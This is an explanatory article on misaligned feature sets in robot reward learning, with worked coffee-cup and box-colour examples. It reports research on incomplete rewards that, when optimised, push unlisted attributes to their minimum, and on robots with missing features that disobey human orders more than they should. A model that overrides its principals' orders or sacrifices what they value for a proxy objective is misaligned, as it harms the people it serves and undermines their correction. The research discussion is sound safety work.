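# Misaligned feature sets in robot learning: missing features, irrelevant features and their remedies

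## How a robot uses features to interpret guidance

Reward learning is a branch of robotics in which a robot estimates what people want from the guidance they give it. The guidance may be a demonstration, a push that corrects the arm during a movement, a choice between two attempts, or a remark such as "keep that away from my laptop". The robot uses it to estimate a reward, which is a score for how good a movement is, and then plans the movement that scores highest. Researchers began learning rewards from human behaviour because people are bad at writing the score by hand, according to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020).

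A robot infers a reward from a person's guidance using features, which are the aspects of a task that it can measure. For example, a robot arm that can measure its distance to a laptop can learn to avoid laptops, but without that measurement it has to attribute the same guidance to something else. A feature set is misaligned when it doesn't match the aspects of the task that the person has in mind. It may lack a relevant feature, include an irrelevant one, or measure one incorrectly.

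The standard example is a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) ran this task with real people and a real arm in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) still opens with a version of it.

### States, features and reward

A real arm's state at each instant includes the position and velocity of every joint, but here we need only the position of the cup. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one execution of the task. A feature is a function that gives a number for one aspect of a state or a movement.

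*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) defines three features for a task very like this one. The movement feature adds up squared velocities, so long or fast paths get high values. The table feature is the distance between the cup and the table. The laptop feature is max(0, L − d), where d is the cup's distance from the laptop and L is the radius of a zone around the laptop. Its value is zero outside the zone and grows as the cup moves further in.

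In a toy version, distances are in units of 10 cm, and each trajectory has three states, the start, midpoint and finish. The cup starts 2 units to the left of the laptop and finishes 2 units to the right, and it is 1 unit above the table at both ends. Distance to the laptop is measured horizontally, and L is 2.

Suppose the arm goes straight over the laptop, rising to a height of 2 to clear it. Each of the two steps covers 2 units sideways and 1 unit up or down, so its squared length is 4 + 1 = 5, and the movement total is 10. The heights are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4. The laptop feature is 0 at both ends and 2 at the midpoint, for a total of 2.

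Now suppose the arm swings around, staying at height 1 with a midpoint 2 units to the side. The squared steps are 8 and 8, which add up to 16. The heights add up to 3. The laptop total is 0 because the cup never enters the zone.

The reward combines these totals. Each feature i has a weight θᵢ, a number saying how much the feature counts and in which direction, and the reward of a trajectory τ is the weighted sum

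R(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + θ₃Φ₃(τ),

where Φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory. Take a person who mildly dislikes wasted movement (−0.1), somewhat dislikes a cup carried high (−0.2), and strongly dislikes coffee near the laptop (−1). The route over the laptop scores −1.0 − 0.8 − 2.0 = −3.8. The route around it scores −1.6 − 0.6 − 0 = −2.2, so this person prefers the detour. For someone with the same tastes and no concern for the laptop, the last weight is 0, the scores become −1.8 and −2.2, and the short route wins. The features are the same in both cases, and everything that distinguishes the two people sits in one weight. (Some papers, including the one by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, minimise a cost instead; that is the same quantity with the sign reversed.)

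The sum is linear in the features but not in the position of the cup, because the laptop feature has a kink at the edge of its zone. Linearity rules out interactions between features. In this model, the cup's height adds the same amount to the sum whether or not the cup is above the laptop. If a person thinks the combination should matter, someone has to build a feature for it. Researchers accept this restriction because it leaves only a few numbers to estimate, three in this case, and a person correcting a robot in a kitchen supplies very little data. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same linear form.

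### The noisily rational person

To learn weights from guidance, the robot needs some account of how weights produce guidance. Assuming that people always do the best thing is too strict, since hands slip and a seven-jointed arm is awkward to steer. The usual model assumes instead that a person is more likely to choose an option the better it is, with probability growing exponentially in the reward:

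P(τ) = exp(β·R(τ)) / Σ exp(β·R(τ′)),

where the sum runs over every option τ′ the person could have chosen. Researchers call this the Boltzmann model, or noisy rationality.

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks good options. For the laptop-conscious person, the detour is better by 1.6. If the two routes above are the only options, this person chooses the detour 50% of the time with β = 0, 83% with β = 1, and 99% with β = 3. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 100%. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from a weaker assumption than optimality. If we know only that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best, the Boltzmann model is the distribution that fits this fact while assuming as little else as possible. A wider margin means a lower β.

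Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so β has no meaning until the scale of the weights is fixed. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues fix it by requiring the weight vector to have length one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both theory and experiment, that overestimating β is particularly harmful because the robot then treats a person's accidental errors as deliberate. To avoid guessing β wrongly, some methods estimate it from the data.

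Using a single β also assumes that people attend equally to every feature. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. Someone concentrating on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at widely varying distances even if they care a good deal about that distance, and the robot cannot distinguish them from someone who does not care using the demonstrations alone.

### From guidance to weights

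Jeon and colleagues argue that nearly every kind of guidance fits this model once it is clear which options the person was choosing among and which robot trajectory each option stands for. When a person compares two trajectories, the options and their trajectories are obvious. When a person gives a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories they might have shown. Nobody lists these, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about them can spoil the inference.

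**Demonstrations.** The toy example now has a third route, which passes 1 unit to the side of the laptop at height 2, and the robot considers two hypotheses about the person.

| Route | Movement | Height | Laptop | Reward if the person cares about the laptop | Reward if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 10 | 4 | 2 | −3.8 | −1.8 |
| Past its edge | 12 | 4 | 1 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Around it | 16 | 3 | 0 | −2.2 | −2.2 |

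Suppose the person demonstrates the route around the laptop. With β = 1, someone who cares about the laptop would show this route 61% of the time, and someone who doesn't would show it 27% of the time. If the robot began with even odds, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27), or about 69%, that the person cares. A second identical demonstration raises it to 83%. If the robot had assumed β = 3, the first demonstration alone would have raised it to 85%, which is a small example of the overconfidence problem.

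Real systems work the same way, with more hypotheses and more routes. Summing over all possible trajectories is intractable for a continuous movement, so Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues summed over a sample of 1,500, produced by optimising for randomly drawn weights. They then gave the robot a simulated, perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table. The robot's belief settled on the weight vector that counts only the table feature. A real person's demonstration of the same behaviour led to the same weights, but with the probability spread more widely.

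**Preferences.** If the person instead picks the better of two trajectories, the sum has only two terms and the model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as the usual choice for pairwise judgements. The probability of each answer depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. Suppose the person prefers the route around the laptop to the route over it. The probability of that answer is 83% if the person cares about the laptop and 40% if not, so the robot's belief that the person cares rises from 50% to 67%, slightly less than it rose after a demonstration.

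If the person never errs, each preference divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. In the example, if the movement and height weights are known, preferring the detour shows only that the laptop weight is −0.2 or lower, so it could be −0.3 or −30. Many comparisons, each dividing the space in a different place, narrow the range.

**Pushes.** A push is harder to interpret, because it is a force at one moment and the reward is a score for a whole trajectory. Losey and colleagues bridge the gap in steps:

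1. The robot takes the trajectory it was following and bends it in the direction of the push. Neighbouring points move together, so the path deforms smoothly, and its two ends stay put. The robot treats the bent path as the one the person intended.
2. It assumes that the intended path is approximately the best one for the person, less a penalty for the effort of pushing far from the original.
3. It looks for weights that make the intended path score as far as possible above the original path, while staying close to the weights it already had.

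Step 3 has a short solution. The robot maximises θ·(Φ(intended) − Φ(original)) − (1/2α)‖θ − θ_old‖², where α sets how freely the weights may move. Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(intended) − Φ(original)).

Each weight changes in proportion to the change in its feature total. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) notes that earlier work had reached the same update for full demonstrations, using the demonstrated path instead of the bent one.

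Suppose the robot starts with weights of −0.1 for movement, −0.2 for height and 0 for the laptop, and it sets off over the laptop. The person pushes it onto the route around. Losey and colleagues held the movement weight fixed in their simulations, and this example does the same, with α set to 0.2. The height total fell from 4 to 3, so its weight goes from −0.2 to −0.4. The laptop total fell from 2 to 0, so its weight goes from 0 to −0.4. The route over the laptop now scores −3.4 and the route around it −2.8, so the robot will take the detour next time without being pushed.

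The weight on height also changed, although the person may have had no opinion about height. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. Their remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that the correction changed most, which here would be the laptop feature. They tested it on a simulated person who wanted the cup nearer the table but also tended to drag it towards their own body. That person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. The remedy assumes that the robot's feature set includes the feature the person meant.

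In the user study, the designers also supplied the right feature in advance. Ten people taught a seven-jointed arm to keep a cup upright, to carry it lower, and to keep it away from a laptop. They spent less time and effort with the robot that learned from pushes than with one that yielded to a push and then returned to its old path. But in each task the robot's reward had only two features, movement and the one the task depended on, so the robot had only one weight to learn. The study is good evidence for the update rule, but it doesn't show what happens when the right feature is missing.

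### Where features come from

In the older approach, an engineer writes the features by hand. Hand-written features are easy to read, and a small set of them lets a robot learn from a few corrections. But an engineer in a laboratory cannot know that one household keeps a hearing aid on the kitchen table and another doesn't mind spills. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) states that for most real-world tasks, nobody can list in advance every feature that might matter.

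The alternative to listing features is to have a neural network learn the reward, or the behaviour itself, directly from demonstrations, with camera images or joint readings as input. Whatever the network extracts from that input serves as its features, which are called implicit representations. No one has to specify them, and in principle nothing is left out, because the raw input contains everything the sensors picked up. But Bobu and Peng (2022) point out in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that demonstrations show how to do a task but not what matters in it. Many different networks fit the same demonstrations. If the laptop always stood by the window during training, a network that steers away from bright light fits as well as one that steers away from laptops.

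More varied data would distinguish the two networks, but it could require more demonstrations than a household will provide. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than a hundred papers, estimates that a robot could need thousands of demonstrations per task to perform well across a wide range of situations.

One compromise is to train a neural network on one feature at a time, using input that a person gives about that feature alone. In a feature trace, for example, the person guides the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is absent. More recently, researchers have turned to language models, which can propose features from a description of the task. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the model also writes the code that computes them. Producing features this way takes much less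 effort, but they may not be the ones the person has in mind.

### Three ways a feature set can be wrong

If the robot has only the movement and height features, its feature set is under-specified for the person who cares about the laptop, because no choice of weights expresses what this person wants. The robot will still adjust its two weights when the person pushes it.

A feature set can also be over-complete, meaning that it includes features irrelevant to the task. If the robot has all three features plus the distance to a fruit bowl that nobody cares about, it can still represent the right reward by giving the bowl a weight of zero. But it has to learn that weight from data in which the bowl and the laptop may happen to be side by side. Relevance depends on the task, since a laptop that matters when the cup is full may not matter when the cup is empty. Bobu and Peng note that a set built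 to serve many tasks will necessarily contain features irrelevant to any given task. They add that this would do no harm if the features were independent, but they seldom are in real rooms.

The remaining fault, a poorly learned feature, is easy to mistake for a missing one. Suppose the set contains a laptop feature, but the robot learned it from too few examples, all from one side of the table, so it gives values near zero on the other side. Bobu and Peng separate this fault from a missing feature because the remedy differs. The robot needs more data for the feature it already has, and teaching it a new one would waste the person's time. Bobu, Peng and colleagues found in one comparison that features taught one at a time gave about a third of the error of learning from raw input, but most of that advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

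*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* classifies faults slightly differently, treating features at the wrong level of abstraction as a separate category. For example, a robot may have an accurate laptop feature when the person meant electronics in general, including phones. This could be classed as a poorly learned feature, because its value is wrong whenever a phone is on the table, or as a missing feature, but the choice makes little difference.

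### What an aligned representation would have to do

Bobu, Peng and colleagues turn these faults into requirements. A representation, their general term for whatever the robot uses to summarise its observations, should meet four desiderata:

- It captures every aspect of the task that matters to the person, so that the reward they want can be expressed at all.
- It leaves out irrelevant aspects, so that the robot does not come to depend on spurious correlations.
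- People can teach it with little time and effort.
- People can interpret it, and the robot can use it to explain its behaviour.

They also propose a formula that scores how well a robot's representation φ_R matches a person's representation φ_H:

alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R).

The first term measures how closely a weighted mix of the robot's features, given by the matrix F, can reproduce the person's features, with the squared error summed over all situations. Features that are missing or wrong in some situations raise that error. The restriction to weighted mixes is a proxy for the third requirement, since a simple translation between the two representations should take few examples to learn. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each dimension the robot uses, to discourage irrelevant features. There is no term for interpretability; Bobu, Peng and colleagues expect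 it to follow almost automatically once the translation is easy.

In the toy example, suppose the person's representation consists of height and the laptop feature, and that we sum the error over the five distinct states in the table of routes (the start, the finish and three midpoints). A robot with the same two features reproduces the representation exactly and scores −2λ. Adding the fruit bowl gives −3λ. A robot with only the height feature can at best estimate the laptop value as 0.55 times the height, which leaves an error of 1.73 and a score of −1.73 − λ. When Bobu, Peng and colleagues applied the formula to data from earlier experiments, they set λ to 0.0001. At that value, omitting the laptop feature lowers the score thousands of times as much as adding the bowl. The formula is therefore far more sensitive to missing features than to superfluous ones unless the designer raises λ,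 and it does not specify how far to raise it.

The larger obstacle is that the robot doesn't know φ_H, the person's representation. In those experiments the researchers knew the true features because they had chosen them, but a robot in a kitchen can't observe the person's representation directly. Bobu, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve the optimisation. The robot has only the person's guidance, which it can interpret only through the features it already has.

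## Missing features: why guidance is credited to the wrong thing

When a feature is missing, the robot credits the person's guidance to whichever of its known features changed at the same time.

### One push, misread

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people. Her push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay close to it.

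The same thing can happen with the coffee. Suppose the arm holds the cup at an angle, and the robot has features for movement and height but none for tilt. Its weight on height is −0.5, which amounts to a penalty of 0.5 per unit. The person takes hold of the robot's hand and turns the cup upright. In the process the hand sinks a little. Along the path that the robot takes the person to have intended, the heights add up to 2 units less than before. With a step size α of 0.1, the update rule for pushes gives

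−0.5 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.7.

The penalty on height has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, and the robot has learned nothing about tilt.

Suppose that each extra 0.1 of penalty lowers the planned path by 1 unit of summed height. On the next movement, the robot carries the cup 2 units lower than it did originally. The cup is still tilted, because nothing in the robot's reward favours an upright cup, so the person now objects to both the height and the tilt. If they lift the hand back up by 2 units, the weight returns to −0.7 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.5. After two corrections, the robot returns to its original path with the cup still tilted.

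This is a fairly lucky case. If the path responds half as strongly to the penalty, the robot carries the cup only 1 unit lower, and lifting it back brings the penalty down to 0.6. The next lift brings it to 0.55. The person has to make smaller and smaller corrections to undo a change they never asked for. Bobu and colleagues also studied this nuisance with real pushes.

The remedy in the previous section's example of unintended learning, updating only the weight of the feature that changed most, makes no difference here because that feature is height. Considering the two pushes together would not be enough either. Losey and colleagues treat each correction as independent evidence, whereas Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, interpret a sequence of corrections jointly and found that people conveyed their objectives best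 this way. A robot that interpreted the pushes jointly might detect that the two changes in height cancel out, but it would still have no weight to represent a preference for an upright cup.

### How much credit a known feature absorbs

If the robot learns its weights by a least-squares fit, there is an exact formula for the error. Suppose the person gives each path a numerical score, and the score depends on one feature the robot knows, K, and one that it is missing, M:

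R = θ_K·Φ_K + θ_M·Φ_M.

The robot fits a straight line to the scores using Φ_K alone. The slope of that line is the covariance of Φ_K and R divided by the variance of Φ_K. Substituting the expression for R gives

fitted weight on K = θ_K + δ·θ_M, where δ = Cov(Φ_K, Φ_M) / Var(Φ_K).

The slope δ is the average change in the missing feature for each unit of change in the known one, across the paths in the data. The known feature's estimated weight therefore includes an extra term, the missing feature's weight multiplied by δ, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

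For example, suppose the person doesn't care about the laptop (a true weight of 0) but wants the arm to stay away from their body (a true weight of 1). The robot can measure distance to the laptop but not distance to the person. Both features are distances, so a positive weight means that further away is better. In the first room, the laptop is directly in front of the person. In the second, it is on the opposite side of the table, so moving the cup away from the laptop generally brings it closer to the person.

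| Path | Distance to laptop | Distance to person, first room | Distance to person, second room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In the first room the slope δ is 0.8, so the fitted laptop weight is 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The robot infers that this person is protective of their laptop and chooses path D, which is also the person's favourite. In the second room it chooses D again, but there D brings the coffee closest to the person of all the paths. The slope in the second room is −0.8, so a robot trained there would learn to steer towards laptops.

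More data from the first room would only make the figure of 0.8 more precise. If the slope were zero, the robot would still wrongly ignore the person's body, but it would learn the correct laptop weight. When the robot knows several features, each absorbs a share of the missing feature's weight that depends on how well it helps to predict that feature.

Learning from preferences leads to similar errors, but the formula is no longer exact, because the Bradley–Terry model converts differences in reward into probabilities along a curve. Suppose the person cares about distance to the laptop, with a weight of 1, and compares pairs of paths whose distances differ by 1 unit. A missing feature, unrelated to the distance, adds 2 to the difference in reward in half of the pairs and subtracts 2 in the other half. The person chooses the path further from the laptop 95% of the time in the first half and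 27% in the second, or 61% overall. To reproduce 61%, the robot must learn a laptop weight of 0.45. A least-squares fit to scores would have recovered the correct weight of 1, since the slope is zero. When a robot learns from preferences, a missing feature can therefore weaken the weights on known features even when it is unrelated to them.

### Why uncertainty over the weights doesn't help

Evidence can strongly favour the wrong weights, so a robot can still make mistakes even if it keeps a probability distribution over many sets of weights and acts cautiously until the evidence is clear.

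Suppose the robot is in the first room and considers three possible laptop weights, −1, 0 and 1, with equal probability. The true weight is still 0. But the laptop is in front of the person, so when two paths differ by 1 unit in distance to the laptop, the person chooses the further one 70% of the time. With β = 1, the three weights predict that the person will do this 27%, 50% and 73% of the time, respectively. After 10 choices, 7 of them for the further path, the robot's probability for a weight of 1 rises from 33% to 68%. After 100 choices in the same proportion, it is 99.97%. The probability for the true weight falls to 0.03%, because a weight of 0 predicts the choices badly without the missing feature.

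Bobu and colleagues explain that methods of this kind estimate which hypothesis is correct without testing whether any of them is. The probabilities must add up to 100% across the hypotheses the robot started with. Even if all of them are wrong, the one that best predicts the guidance becomes more probable relative to the others with each new piece of guidance.

*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with the first analysis of this behaviour, in 1966. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves for a broad class of models that belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse, on average, a hypothesis predicts the data than the true distribution would. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave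 posteriors*, likewise describes the limit as the best approximation available within the model. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review, cites exceptions from simulations in which belief settled on a blend of hypotheses that predicted better than any single one. Blending hypotheses that all lack a tilt feature still does not supply one.

This misplaced confidence also affects whether a robot follows orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who orders an action and a robot that uses the order to update its estimate of the person's weights. The robot takes whichever action scores best on that estimate, even if the person ordered a different one. When the robot has the right features and the person sometimes makes mistakes, this works better than blind obedience. When features are missing, the robot obeys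 less often than it should and can do worse than one that always follows orders. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still outperformed the blindly obedient one.

The robot will never follow some orders. Suppose three routes have values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on its two features. Whatever the weights, either the first or the last route scores at least as well as the middle one. If only the middle route avoids the person's elbow, and the robot has no feature for elbows, it won't take that route however often the person orders it to. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never follows an order that no weighting makes best.

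### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

So far the errors have come from learning the wrong weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that an incomplete reward can do harm even if a person writes it carefully by hand. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one.
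- Resources are limited. The possible states satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also rises with each attribute, so getting more of one eventually means giving up some of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The robot's reward depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of them. The robot keeps improving this reward until it reaches or approaches the highest value possible.

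If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further to raise one that its objective includes. This needn't be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which optimising an incomplete reward is disastrous. If the set of possible states that give the person at least utility u is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, however low, then optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes the person's utility to u or lower, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, the guarantee fails. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

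The proof uses the same trade. Among the states that give the person a utility of at least u, one scores highest on the robot's reward. From there, the robot can slightly lower an omitted attribute to raise one in its reward. The new state is possible and scores higher, so the person's utility must now be below u. The argument works for any reward that rises with the included attributes, so changing their weights doesn't avoid the problem.

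Diminishing returns are, roughly, a sufficient condition for compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources it uses. Sensitivity must fall towards zero as the attribute grows. The utility and the constraint must also each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the resources used per unit increase in any attribute must never drop below some positive minimum.

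Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement. As these rise and the other two fall, utility increases to 20, when all four equal 5, and then decreases. The system's optimum is about 7.1 for each rewarded attribute and 0 for the others, for a utility of 14.1, which is lower than at the start. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of rewarded attributes, utility eventually dropped below its starting value each time.

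The example illustrates the decline better than unlimited loss. The square of an attribute rises with the attribute only while the attribute is positive, so the model's assumptions hold only with a floor of zero, and with that floor the damage stops at 14.1. The coffee-carrying arm has a similar limit. If its reward covers only short paths and low heights, it will move closer to the laptop for a slightly shorter or lower path, but its clearance can't go below zero. The result about floors therefore applies more directly to this arm than the theorem about arbitrarily large losses.

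Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies, for which they also assume that the utility and constraint functions are smooth, that utility is concave and that the constraint is convex. In one, the robot keeps the omitted attributes exactly as they are. Any gain in its reward is then a real gain for the person, if the person has written the reward to match their utility with those attributes held constant. But the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

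The other remedy is for the person to update the reward regularly or switch the robot off. In the worst case, updating achieves nothing, because the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the person can react. The safest policy is then to switch it off immediately. If the robot is efficient, meaning it never sacrifices an attribute without using the resources, the person can do better by rewarding whichever attributes have the highest sensitivity at that moment. In the recommendation example, these are initially revenue and engagement, and the person should stop when all four attributes are equally sensitive, at 5 each. The robot must also work slowly compared with the person's updates and not interfere with them.

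Combining the remedies gives the strongest guarantee. If the person always rewards the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant, the process converges to the best possible state. But this requires the difficult assumptions behind both remedies. Regular updates also assume that the person can add any attribute to the reward when it becomes important. If the robot has no tilt feature, the person can't add tilt to the reward, however often they update the weights.

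### Mistaking the options a person had

A robot can have every relevant feature and still misinterpret a person's choice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses cases where people value a state partly for what it leads to. A standard learning algorithm then learns a mixture of what people want for its own sake and what they want as a means to something else. In the paper's main example, even a small amount of mixing produces severe misalignment.

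A robot can also misinterpret a choice if it is wrong about which options the person was considering. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) introduces the problem with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because it is the only one she notices. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is also on the shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

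In the coffee cup example, suppose the person cares about the laptop but can't reach far enough to guide the arm around it. They can only move the cup over the laptop or past its edge, and they demonstrate the route past the edge. If the robot accounts for the limited reach, its belief that the person cares about the laptop rises from 50% to 61%. If it assumes that all three routes were available, its belief falls to 45%, because someone who cared would more probably have gone around. If it assumes that the only options were past the edge and around the laptop, its belief falls to 36%, because the person's best available route is the worse of those two.

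Freedman and colleagues tested errors like these in four simulated gridworlds, each a 20-by-20 map with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. The reward depended on lava, on reaching the goal and on the number of steps. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own set of options, and the robot inferred the reward using a different set. The researchers compared the result with what a robot using the correct set would have done. They call the difference in reward regret, so a negative value means that the mistake happened to help. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake:

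| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best path in either set? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| A partly different set | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and some extra | No | 0.228 |
| A partly different set | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot often behaved just as well with the wrong set. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In one such case, the person had two poor paths available and demonstrated the one that crossed slightly less lava. Every alternative in the robot's set was shorter and crossed even less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long paths through lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

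The first two rows are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would make the same choice from either set, then swapping the two sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. The coffee example works this way too. In the previous section, choosing the detour raised the robot's belief that the person cares about the laptop to 69% with three options and 67% with two, so confusing the two cases costs 2 points in one direction and gains 2 in the other. (Assuming too few options made the robot less certain here, whereas in the gridworlds it made the robot more certain on average.)

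These mistakes are harmless only on average, and only if they are equally likely in each direction. Real mistakes probably lean one way. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end". The person never considered a path that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed the person had considered that path and rejected it, which led to a regret of 0.666.

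If the person chooses something outside the robot's set, the robot at least has a clear sign that its assumptions are wrong. For the remaining cases, Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the disastrous kind of mistake less likely. In the coffee example, the robot's belief ends at 45% instead of 36%, which is a smaller error, but it still moves in the wrong direction. The suggestion is also based on simulated people whose options the researchers mostly drew at random.

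## Irrelevant features: why spurious correlations are learned

An over-complete feature set can express the reward a person wants, but the wrong weights may fit the person's guidance as well as the right ones. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should learn to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one, so size and colour explain the answers equally well. If the robot then meets a large blue box next to a small red one, the reward it learned could favour either.

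### Splitting the credit between size and colour

Suppose the robot has two features, size (1 for a large box, 0 for a small one) and redness (1 for red, 0 for blue), with weights θ_S and θ_C. In every comparison the boxes differ by 1 in size and by 1 in redness. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(large red box preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_S + θ_C))).

The two weights appear only as a sum. If the sum is k, the weights (k, 0), (0, k) and (−k, 2k) predict every answer equally well.

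The learning algorithm determines which pair of weights the robot learns. Designers often add a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Training that starts from zero has a similar effect, because each step changes the weights in proportion to the feature differences. Both differences are 1, so both weights grow at the same rate. Either way, the robot arrives at the smallest-norm solution, θ_S = θ_C = k/2. The large blue box and the small red box then both score k/2, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them.

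The tie depends on the units. If redness runs from 0 to 2 instead, the answers fix θ_S + 2θ_C = k, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are θ_S = k/5 and θ_C = 2k/5. The large blue box then scores k/5 and the small red one scores 4k/5, so the robot picks the small red box. Penalising the absolute size of the weights, which engineers do to make a reward depend on few features, makes the problem worse by putting all the weight on redness, because redness can fit the answers with a smaller weight than size can.

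Neural networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly. Hwang and colleagues trained rewards on preferences alone, and the rewards were then tested on ranking pairs after the colours were reversed. In a simulated picking task, they ranked 54% of pairs correctly when the input was the state of the scene, which is close to a tie, and 17% when it was camera images, which means that colour dominated. In a placing task with state input, however, they ranked 83% correctly.

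More irrelevant features make the problem worse. Suppose n irrelevant features track size perfectly, and all n + 1 features have the same scale. Each feature then receives a weight of k/(n + 1). If the large box later has none of the irrelevant features and the small box has all of them, the large box scores k/(n + 1) and the small box scores nk/(n + 1). With three irrelevant features, these scores are k/4 and 3k/4, so the robot chooses the small box. If only some of the irrelevant features switch to the small box, the robot still chooses wrongly when more than (n + 1)/2 of them switch.

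A robot that keeps a probability distribution over weights handles this case better than a missing feature, where more evidence made it confident in the wrong answer. If it starts with independent Gaussian priors of equal variance on θ_S and θ_C, the comparisons narrow its belief about their sum but leave its belief about their difference as wide as before, so it remains uncertain how to split the weight between the two features.

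### Perfect and imperfect correlation

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help when the correlation is perfect, because each one constrains only the sum θ_S + θ_C. When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, their baseline methods improved only marginally.

If the correlation is imperfect, more data can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose 10% of the comparisons show a large blue box and a small red one, and a person with true weights of 2 for size and 0 for redness picks the larger box 88% of the time. The usual comparisons imply θ_S + θ_C = 2. In the unusual ones, the redness difference is −1, so they imply θ_S − θ_C = 2. Only the correct weights satisfy both equations.

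The robot needs more data when the unusual comparisons are rarer. If they make up a fraction q of the comparisons, a precise estimate of the redness weight takes about 1/(4q(1 − q)) times as many comparisons as an even mixture would. This factor is 2.8 when q is 10% and 25 when q is 1%, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero.

Even with enough data, the learned reward may still depend on redness if training stops too early. Averaged over all comparisons, the redness difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the first training step from zero gives redness 80% as much weight as size, and later steps have to remove that weight. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built gridworld tasks in which a misleading cue held in 90% of training environments, and standard preference learning still often rewarded the cue.

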